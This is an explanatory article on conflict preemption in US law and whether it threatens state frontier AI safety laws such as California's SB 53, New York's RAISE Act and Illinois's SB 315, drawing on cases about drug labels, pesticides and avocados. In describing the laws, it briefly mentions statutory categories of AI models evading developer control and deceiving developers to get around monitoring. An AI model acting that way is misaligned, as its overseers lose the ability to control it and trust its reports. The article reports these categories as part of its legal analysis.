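# Conflict preemption and state frontier AI safety laws

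## What is conflict preemption?

Conflict preemption is the rule of American constitutional law that a state law gives way when it conflicts with valid federal law. Congress legislates for the whole country within the powers listed in the Constitution, while each state has a general power, called the police power, to regulate for health, safety and welfare. Both often regulate the same conduct by the same company. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines which rule the company must follow. Drug makers, airlines, banks and car manufacturers have all litigated it. AI developers now have reason to do so too, because California has passed SB 53 and New York has passed the RAISE Act, statutes that require companies training the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

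### What counts as supreme law

The rule comes from Article VI of the Constitution. Its Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", despite anything "to the Contrary" in state law. Those last words are why the law professor Michael Herz, in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), treats all preemption as resting on some kind of conflict. The conflicting state law can be a statute or a duty that judges have developed through lawsuits, such as a manufacturer's duty to warn its customers.

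The Supremacy Clause doesn't list agency regulations, but courts routinely give them preemptive effect. A regulation displaces state law only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from an advocacy group, quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to override a state, until Congress confers power on it.

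In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a federal agency can use power delegated by Congress to displace state law. A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to a man who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, finding that the label should have warned him. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" those required under it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the statute displaced the Missouri claim. The majority relied not only on the EPA's scientific opinion but also on regulations that required Monsanto to use the approved label or face civil and criminal penalties. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined in dissent by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that the approval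 was only evidence that the label complied with the statute and lacked the force of law, meaning the binding legal effect of statutes and valid regulations.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but also wrote a separate opinion, which no other justice joined. As Herz recounts in The Regulatory Review, Thomas doubts that an agency regulation is "supreme" law. If a majority of the Court agreed with him, regulations could no longer preempt state law. No majority has done so, and for now a valid regulation can still preempt state law.

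### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, which is called express preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The Act forbids states to make any law "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court relied on it to stop states from enforcing their own guidelines on fare advertising.

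In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution lets Congress regulate individuals, not states, so a preemption clause must give private parties rights or place restrictions on them. A clause that only ordered state legislatures to stop legislating would not qualify. The airline clause is worded as a command to states, but it qualifies because in effect it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of state rules on fares, routes and services.

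Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has written nothing about it. Under field preemption, federal law occupies an area so completely that no state rule survives there, even one that agrees with federal law. The registration of foreign nationals is such a field. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to violate the federal requirement to carry registration documents, even though the provision added no new requirement. Because the consequences are so sweeping, judges hesitate to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself.

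Conflict preemption is narrower because it displaces only state rules that conflict with federal law. It takes two forms. Impossibility preemption applies when a regulated party cannot obey both laws. In the standard example, from a 1963 case, a federal rule bans selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state rule bans selling those with less than 8%, so no avocado can satisfy both. Obstacle preemption applies when a party could obey both laws, but the state law stands in the way of the "full purposes and objectives" of Congress. The Court has called impossibility a "demanding defense". It has also warned judges that obstacle preemption does not permit a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether a state law is in tension with federal aims.

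These categories overlap. The Court has described field preemption as a kind of conflict preemption. An express preemption clause also does not rule out implied preemption. In a 2000 case on car airbags, the justices found that a federal statute's preemption clause did not cover the plaintiff's claim, but held that federal law preempted the claim anyway because the two conflicted. A company challenging a state law will therefore usually plead every preemption theory it can.

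### One label, two tests

A hypothetical example shows how the two conflict tests differ. Suppose Congress authorises an agency to regulate labels on household solvents, and the agency orders that every can carry the word CAUTION and no other signal word. A state then requires the word WARNING. A manufacturer cannot obey both rules, because printing WARNING breaks the federal rule and omitting it breaks the state rule. This meets the impossibility test, and a court need not ask what Congress was trying to achieve.

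Now suppose the agency lets manufacturers choose between a printed warning and a pictogram. Congress has told it to find out which works better, and the agency says it wants both on sale for five years so that it can compare injuries. The state requires the pictogram on every can. A manufacturer can obey both laws by choosing the pictogram, so the state law passes the impossibility test. But the state law also removes the choice and ruins the comparison, so a court could well hold that it fails the obstacle test.

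The outcome in the second version depends almost entirely on why the federal rule leaves a choice. If the agency had offered two options only to spare manufacturers a small printing cost, the state's rule would frustrate nothing that Congress cared much about and would probably stand, even though the texts of both rules would be the same. Obstacle preemption therefore requires judges to reason about purpose, which is easier to dispute than wording.

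Congress could make this analysis unnecessary by including an express preemption clause. If the solvent statute barred state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones, the pictogram rule would very likely be preempted, whatever the agency's motives. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court applies such clauses even when a company could comply with both the state and federal requirements.

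The hardest disputes tend to involve a state that pursues the same goal as the federal government but goes further. In The Regulatory Review, Herz uses the example of a federal rule that cuts emissions by 50% and a New York rule that cuts them by 75%. A factory that meets New York's standard also meets the federal one, which suggests that there is no conflict. But federal officials chose 50% after weighing costs against benefits, and New York's rule imposes a burden that they decided against. Lawyers call a federal standard a floor if states may demand more and a ceiling if they may not. Without clear wording from Congress, a court has to decide which one the standard is. State disclosure rules for AI developers would raise the same issue if Congress enacted lighter ones.

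### The presumption against preemption

The presumption against preemption gives judges a starting point when the evidence about Congress's purpose is thin. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), a dispute over grain warehouses, the Supreme Court said it would assume that federal law leaves the states' historic police powers alone "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". In practice, when a federal statute has two plausible readings, the court takes the one that lets the state law survive. In *Rice* itself, the Court still held that many of the state rules at issue were preempted, because Congress had amended the warehouse statute to make the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federally licensed warehouses "exclusive", which the Court found clear enough.

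The Court has since varied in when it applies the presumption. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), on state regulation of maritime commerce, it declined to apply the presumption because the federal government had a long history of regulating the area. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it applied the presumption to drug labels, even though the federal government had regulated them for more than a century. The Court explained that the presumption depends on the historic presence of state law, not the absence of federal regulation. Adkins and colleagues consider the question unsettled. It could matter a good deal for AI, which neither the states nor the federal government has regulated for long. A judge will probably start from the presumption if they see a frontier AI law as a public safety measure, but may not if they see it as touching national security.

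Judges disagree partly about what preemption is. Bloomberg Law's *PLIVA Inc. v. Mensing*, a commentary on a drug-labelling case, traces the Court's divisions to the interpretive principles that the justices bring to federal-state conflicts. Sometimes the justices treat implied preemption as a search for what Congress intended, and a presumption about that intent is a natural starting point. At other times they ask only whether the two laws can coexist, and the presumption matters less. The Court has called the presumption one of the "cornerstones" of this area of law and has later decided major cases without mentioning it.

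Judges' views about federalism also affect preemption rulings, though not along the usual party lines. Thomas rejects obstacle preemption altogether because, in his view, courts use it to strike down state laws over "generalized notions of congressional purposes" that appear nowhere in a statute's text. Gorsuch joined him in 2020, but as of 2023 this was still a minority view. *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh favour broader preemption. The post, written in April, also suggested that Monsanto might struggle to get five votes in the Roundup case, but Monsanto got seven, including Thomas's. The most likely explanation is that the pesticide statute has an express preemption clause, which gives a judge who distrusts unwritten purposes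 some text to apply. This makes it risky to predict votes in one preemption case from votes in another.

The Court has cut back the presumption in cases about express preemption clauses. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), Puerto Rico had passed its own bankruptcy law for public bodies and argued that the presumption required a narrow reading of the federal bankruptcy code's preemption clause. The Court rejected that argument. It held that the clause's plain text "begins and ends our analysis", according to Bexis (2016), a blogger on drug and device law. Several federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have since dropped the presumption in express preemption cases, but the Third Circuit has kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated.

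*Durnell* makes the Third Circuit's position harder to defend. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm writing from the manufacturers' side, points out that the majority never mentioned a presumption, although the Court had relied on one in 2005 when it read the same pesticide clause. Silence is weaker evidence than a holding, but seven justices interpreted the clause without using the presumption. *Durnell* does not remove the presumption from implied preemption, where there is no clause to interpret. No express preemption clause covers state AI laws today, so the presumption could still help them.

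### A conflict with what?

A challenger has to identify a federal law that the state law conflicts with. The U.S. Supreme Court restated this rule on April 22, 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, when it allowed a wounded soldier's negligence suit against a military contractor to go ahead under South Carolina law. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, quoted a 1988 decision to say that there is no preemption "in vacuo" (in a vacuum). He also quoted *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) to say that the federal rights or restrictions in question "must stem from either the Constitution itself or a valid statute enacted by Congress."

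So a state law is not preempted just because its subject is nationally important or a single national rule would be convenient. The Court did leave room for a few areas of "uniquely federal interests", in which judges make federal rules without waiting for Congress. Even there, a challenger must show a "significant conflict" between state law and an identifiable federal policy or interest. The majority stressed that the exception is narrow and will rarely apply to a lawsuit between private parties that does not affect the federal government's own rights and duties.

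Alito, joined by Roberts and Kavanaugh, dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. He would have found that the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government preempted the suit. The dissenters also pointed to a constitutional source, but they gave it far more reach than the majority would.

Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption*, an environmental law commentary, concludes from *Hencely* that to challenge a state climate law, the Trump administration will generally have to name a specific federal statute that precludes the state's action. It adds that *Hencely* does not guarantee that states will win, because each dispute depends on its own statutes. The same reasoning applies to AI, where there are fewer federal statutes to name.

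### Why the question is live

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set his administration against many state AI laws, and a new AI Litigation Task Force is to challenge them in court. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an early 2026 client note from the law firm Manatt, observes that executive orders do not preempt state law on their own. The government's lawyers, or a developer bringing its own suit, must therefore show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a statute Congress wrote for other purposes. California's SB 53 is already in force, and Manatt warns that companies that stop compliance work now are betting on litigation that could take years.

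## What do the state frontier AI laws require?

Three states have enacted laws on severe risks from the most capable AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three mainly require disclosure, but they also require large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Colorado's AI Act is often listed with them, but it concerns discrimination.

Only California's law is in force so far. The state enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators still had to pass as a separate amendment. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals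 and replaces the original article, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 may be out of date. Much of the new article matches SB 53 word for word.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some of its main duties don't apply until 2028.

### Which companies and models the laws cover

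The three laws share two thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer.

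Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, which leaves little means of enforcing the smaller developers' duties.

Each state's law defines "catastrophic risk" the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder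 or theft. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a state can't use these laws to demand an account of the risks a military operation creates.

The computing threshold may exclude more models than legislators expected. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If Kaplan's count follows the statutory method, those models are not "frontier models" in any of the three states. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them, cover them in its safety framework, or report incidents involving them.

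Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the compute threshold. Its duties would apply to that model. They would go slightly further in California, where SB 53's whistleblower rules cover dangers from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, whatever its size.

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss more of the leading models over time. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and to align them with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to make them. Until then, the laws may apply much more narrowly than the word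 "frontier" suggests, which would also leave less room for conflict with federal law.

### What developers must do

The laws mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The states leave each company to set the danger thresholds and choose the safeguards, but a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks state law. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

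Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release each new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in the system card, the technical document they already tend to publish with a new model.

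Incident reports go to state officials and stay out of public records. Only four kinds of incident trigger a report. The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

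The main differences between the states lie in deadlines, audits and registration.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers; yearly review | Same | Same |
| Report with a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
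| Serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to another schedule |
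| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure filing and fee | No | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

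The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Under SB 53, if an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

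New York's requirements for developers may grow, because the RAISE Act lets the new office write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. A company that sued over the whole act now would be challenging requirements the office has not finished writing.

For most duties, a company operating in all three states can comply with every state's version by meeting the strictest one. For example, an incident report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Levi and colleagues describe the laws as part of an emerging patchwork, which is a fair complaint about cost. But the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for the overlapping duties.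 Differences among state laws also don't amount to a conflict with federal law.

### Outside audits

Of the three states, only Illinois makes developers hire an auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules and assesses its internal controls. It sees unredacted documents, though the company can insist on precautions such as having the auditor read them on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

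California and New York require a developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins treat this as a policy commitment written by the company itself. California has since passed two laws on auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registry must exist by January 1, 2029, and unregistered people may not carry out covered audits after that. These rules determine who may audit but do not require developers to undergo an audit.

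The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Later in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

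### Bills that take a different approach

Michigan's HB 4668 would also require safety plans and protect employees who report dangers, but it uses different thresholds. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, describes a test based partly on whether a model's computing power cost at least $5 million. Efficiency gains would weaken this test as well, since they make training cheaper. A "critical risk" under the bill involves more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the number in the enacted laws, or more than $1 billion in damage. A House committee reported the bill favourably in September 2025, but it has not become law. Its last recorded step, listed by LegiList in *HB 4668* (2025), was a referral to the Committee on Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026.

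Illinois legislators have also considered a bill that would give federal agencies a much larger role. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was introduced in February 2026 and is separate from the enacted SB 315. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication conditions through a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Under such a law, a company's federal commitments would usually meet the state's requirements too, leaving less room for conflict between state and federal requirements.

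### Clauses that reduce conflict with federal law

The three enacted laws use narrower methods. They let a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or "to comply with any federal or state law". The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

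Suppose a federal agency classifies the results of a test on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. SB 53 requires a summary of the results, but federal law forbids publishing them. SB 53's redaction clause lets the developer comply with both laws by publishing the report without that passage and noting that it removed something for national security reasons. This removes one of the easiest impossibility arguments a challenger could make.

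But the clause covers only published documents. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go directly to state officials. The states keep these out of public records, and in California the officials must strongly consider national security before passing incident reports on. These protections may not help a developer if federal law or a federal contract forbids it to share the information with anyone outside the federal government.

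SB 53 has two further clauses for such cases. Under one, a frontier developer's contract with a federal body prevails wherever the act "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. If a contract for a classified model forbade the company to discuss incidents with state officials, the duty to report them to California would not apply, but the rest of SB 53 would. The act does not define "strictly", but the word suggests that the contract must rule out compliance, not just make it awkward or unwelcome to the agency.

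The other clause states that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This changes little, because the Supremacy Clause already produces that result. But together with a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part, the phrase "to the extent" encourages a judge to set aside a single duty instead of the whole statute.

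The RAISE Act has a severability clause but no exception for federal contracts and no clause on preemption. The sections of the Illinois act that set out developers' duties also lack both an exception for federal contracts and a clause on preemption. A contractor facing the same secrecy term in New York or Illinois would therefore have to persuade a court that federal law displaces the state duty, while in California it could rely on the state's own statute.

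All three states can also accept federal rules in place of some of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's rules and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard can then satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by meeting that standard. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California.

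Federal guidance normally lacks the force of law, so it can't displace SB 53 on its own, but California can choose to accept it as a substitute. Once a developer opts in to the federal standard, failing to meet it violates state law, even if the federal government treats the standard as voluntary.

New York's version is similar to California's, except that developers must also send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. In both states, the arrangement covers only incident reporting, so the framework and transparency report requirements still apply.

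Illinois offers broader relief by treating a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with the whole state act, to the extent that it meets the standard. But it also sets a stricter condition, because the state can designate only a federal standard that also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to its own. Latham & Watkins note that President Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. They suggest that a federal framework could qualify if the administration went further and required audits, incident reporting and risk assessments.

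### What the laws leave to developers

None of the three laws requires a company to get a licence for a model or lets state officials approve or reject a release. They also do not dictate what a model may say or how it must answer. A developer that publishes its documents on time can release a model that state officials consider dangerous if its own framework allows the release.

The requirement closest to a licence is the disclosure filing in New York and Illinois. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement contains the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, not a safety case. Neither act lists safety grounds for refusing it, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. A challenger could still point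 out that the text makes filing a condition of operating.

A company's duty to follow its own framework can also restrict a release. If the framework promises that a model with certain capabilities won't be deployed without specific safeguards, deploying it without them violates state law. A federal agency might want the model sooner, perhaps for a defence project. The company could lawfully meet that request by amending its framework and publishing its reasons. State law would require the company to make the change public, but wouldn't force it to choose between state and federal law.

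## When is it impossible to obey both state and federal law?

A company that pleads impossibility must show that it can't obey the state law without breaking a federal one. It isn't enough that obeying both would be expensive or inconvenient. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a case about avocados and has since worked out most of the details in lawsuits over drug labels. The result in those lawsuits usually depends on whether the manufacturer could have changed the label without first getting federal permission.

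### Avocados and the physical impossibility test

California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil by weight to keep out immature fruit, which doesn't ripen properly and is hard for even experienced grocers to spot. Federal marketing orders for South Florida used picking date, size and weight to test maturity, not oil content, so California could turn away Florida avocados that met the federal standard. The growers sued, and in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963) the Supreme Court rejected their preemption claim by five votes to four.

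Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that state law must give way, whatever Congress intended, where obeying both sets of rules is a "physical impossibility". The growers could obey both. The federal order set an earliest picking date but no deadline, so they could leave the fruit on the tree until it reached 8% oil and then sell it in California. The commercially important Florida varieties reached that level while still in prime condition for sale.

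The growers also suggested that a federal certificate of maturity should protect their fruit from stricter state rules, but Brennan dismissed the suggestion. The Secretary of Agriculture had considered physical and chemical tests for Florida avocados and rejected them as unreliable, but that did not help the growers either. After *Florida Lime*, a state rule that only requires more than the federal minimum will nearly always survive a claim that obeying both laws is impossible.

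### Brand-name drugs: *Wyeth v. Levine*

In 2000 a physician assistant in Vermont injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan into Diana Levine, a musician, by "IV push", which delivers the drug directly into a vein. Some of it entered an artery. Levine developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that the label should have warned more strongly against the method, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million. Some of the facts favored Wyeth. Justice Samuel Alito counted "six separate warnings" about IV push on the existing label, and the assistant had given a larger dose than the label prescribed, as the FDA Law Blog recounts.

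In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug maker Wyeth argued that it couldn't have given a stronger warning because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its label. Drug makers normally need the FDA's approval before they change a label, but a regulation on "changes being effected" lets the maker of a brand-name drug add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for approval. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Wyeth could have used this regulation, and so could have complied with both state and federal law. The FDA might have rejected the new warning afterwards, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have done so.

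Wyeth also relied on a statement by the FDA. In 2006 the agency had issued a labelling rule with a preamble, an introduction that explains a regulation but isn't part of it. There the FDA declared that its approval of a label preempts conflicting state law. The Court refused to defer to this view. Dickinson, in *Chevron's sliding scale in Wyeth v. Levine*, points out that the refusal fit poorly with the practice at the time of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

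The justices reasoned that Congress had not given the FDA power to declare state law preempted. The agency had also said, when it proposed the rule in 2000, that the rule would not preempt state law, and it then reversed itself without giving the states a chance to comment. It had also long regarded state lawsuits as a useful addition to its own work. The Court would still consider an agency's explanation of how a state law affects a federal programme, and would give it more weight if it was thorough and consistent. But the agency's opinion could not establish a conflict if the regulations themselves did not create one.

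### Generic drugs: *PLIVA v. Mensing* and *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*

Generic manufacturers have no such power over their labels. Federal law lets them sell a copy of an approved drug without repeating the original safety trials, but the copy must carry the same label as the brand-name drug. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often permanent movement disorder. They argued that state law required the manufacturers to warn of the danger more clearly.

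In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law preempted patients' state-law claims that generic drug makers had failed to warn them adequately. The FDA told the Court that a generic maker could use the "changes being effected" regulation only to match a new brand-name label, and could not send its own warning letters to doctors. The maker could ask the FDA to strengthen the label for everyone, but Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, thought this was not enough to avoid preemption. He asked whether the company "could independently do under federal law what state law requires of it", and reasoned that a company that must first persuade a federal agency cannot act independently.

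Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, would have made the manufacturers prove that the FDA would have refused permission. They had not asked, so nobody knew whether compliance was impossible. Her objection seems fair, since the majority let companies win because they lacked a permission they had never sought. The majority answered that almost any conflict would disappear if courts could imagine a federal agency changing its rules on request. Thomas conceded that, to the two women, the difference from *Wyeth* "makes little sense". They could have sued the brand-name drug's maker if their pharmacists had dispensed that version.

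In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether a patient could avoid this result by challenging the drug's design instead of its label. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and suffered a reaction that destroyed about two-thirds of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million under New Hampshire law, which held manufacturers liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Mutual couldn't change the drug's composition, because a generic must have the same active ingredient as the original. Its only way to meet the state's safety standard was to strengthen the warning, and *Mensing* had already established that a generic maker could not do that.

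The appeals court had reasoned that Mutual could obey both laws by not selling sulindac at all. The Supreme Court rejected this "stop selling" argument, again by five votes to four. Alito wrote that a company trying to meet both sets of duties does not have to leave the market. If it did, impossibility preemption would be "all but meaningless", because anyone can comply with two contradictory product rules by selling no product. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that Mutual could withdraw the drug or pay damages as a cost of selling it.

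These rulings explain why generic makers usually succeed with the impossibility defence and brand-name makers usually fail. The FDA could remove this difference, because it comes from a federal regulation and not from the patients or the danger. In 2013 the agency proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would have exposed them to the same lawsuits as brand-name companies, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018. Federal rules similarly fixed the Roundup label, though in *Monsanto v. Durnell* the U.S. Supreme Court relied on an express preemption clause instead of impossibility.

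### Proof that the agency would have refused: *Merck v. Albrecht*

A brand-name maker can still win if it shows that the FDA would have rejected the warning. Merck tried this when more than 500 patients sued over Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug that they blamed for unusual fractures of the thigh bone. The original 1995 label did not mention these fractures. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) recounts that Merck asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to mention them. The agency let Merck list the fractures among the adverse reactions but rejected its proposed text for the more prominent warnings section. Merck took this as a refusal of any such warning. The patients said that the FDA had objected only to Merck's wording, because the term "stress fractures" understated the problem.

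The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts with a clearer test, without deciding who was right. All nine justices agreed with that outcome. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), a manufacturer must show that it "fully informed the FDA of the justifications for the warning" that state law required, and that the FDA then told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides this, which manufacturers welcomed because juries tend to sympathise with injured patients.

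Breyer's majority opinion in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) also limited which agency actions can prove that obeying both laws is impossible. Because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, the action must carry the force of law. Breyer's examples were a regulation issued after public notice and comment and a formal rejection of a proposed warning. An official's informal remark that the agency dislikes a warning would not qualify.

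Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. He pointed out that since 2007 Congress has required the FDA to act when it learns of new safety information that belongs on a label. He argued that if the agency knows about a risk and orders no change, it may have concluded that no warning is justified. Breyer's rule leaves little room for that inference, which matters for any regulator that often makes decisions by doing nothing.

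### Federal approval and state bans: *GenBioPro v. Raynes*

In the drug-label cases, state law demanded a change that federal law might forbid. West Virginia went further and banned most uses of mifepristone, an abortion drug that the FDA had approved. The state's 2022 law bans abortion by any method, including medicines, with a few exceptions such as medical emergencies. Medical professionals who break it lose their licences, and other people face three to ten years in prison. GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, argued that it couldn't comply with both laws because the FDA had authorised the drug's sale while the state had banned its use.

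The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument two to one in *GenBioPro, Inc. v. Raynes* (2025). It started from the presumption against preemption because states have long regulated abortion. It found no field preemption because West Virginia regulated whether an abortion could take place, while the FDA regulated how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug when one does.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson then dismissed both conflict arguments on the ground that Congress had never guaranteed nationwide access to mifepristone. A 2007 statute lets the FDA impose special safety rules on high-risk drugs and requires that those rules "not be unduly burdensome on patient access". Wilkinson read this as a limit on the FDA, not on the states. He added that if GenBioPro were right, states couldn't even restrict prescriptions of fentanyl, which the FDA regulates under the same statute.

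Judge DeAndrea Benjamin dissented. She would have held that federal law occupied the narrow field of drugs under these special rules, and that West Virginia's ban obstructed Congress's aim of keeping burdens on patients low. In her view, it "defies all logic" for the FDA to limit burdens while each state adds its own. GenBioPro had also argued impossibility, but she did not rely on it. Federal approval allows a company to sell a drug but does not require it to, so a company that sells nothing in West Virginia breaks no federal law.

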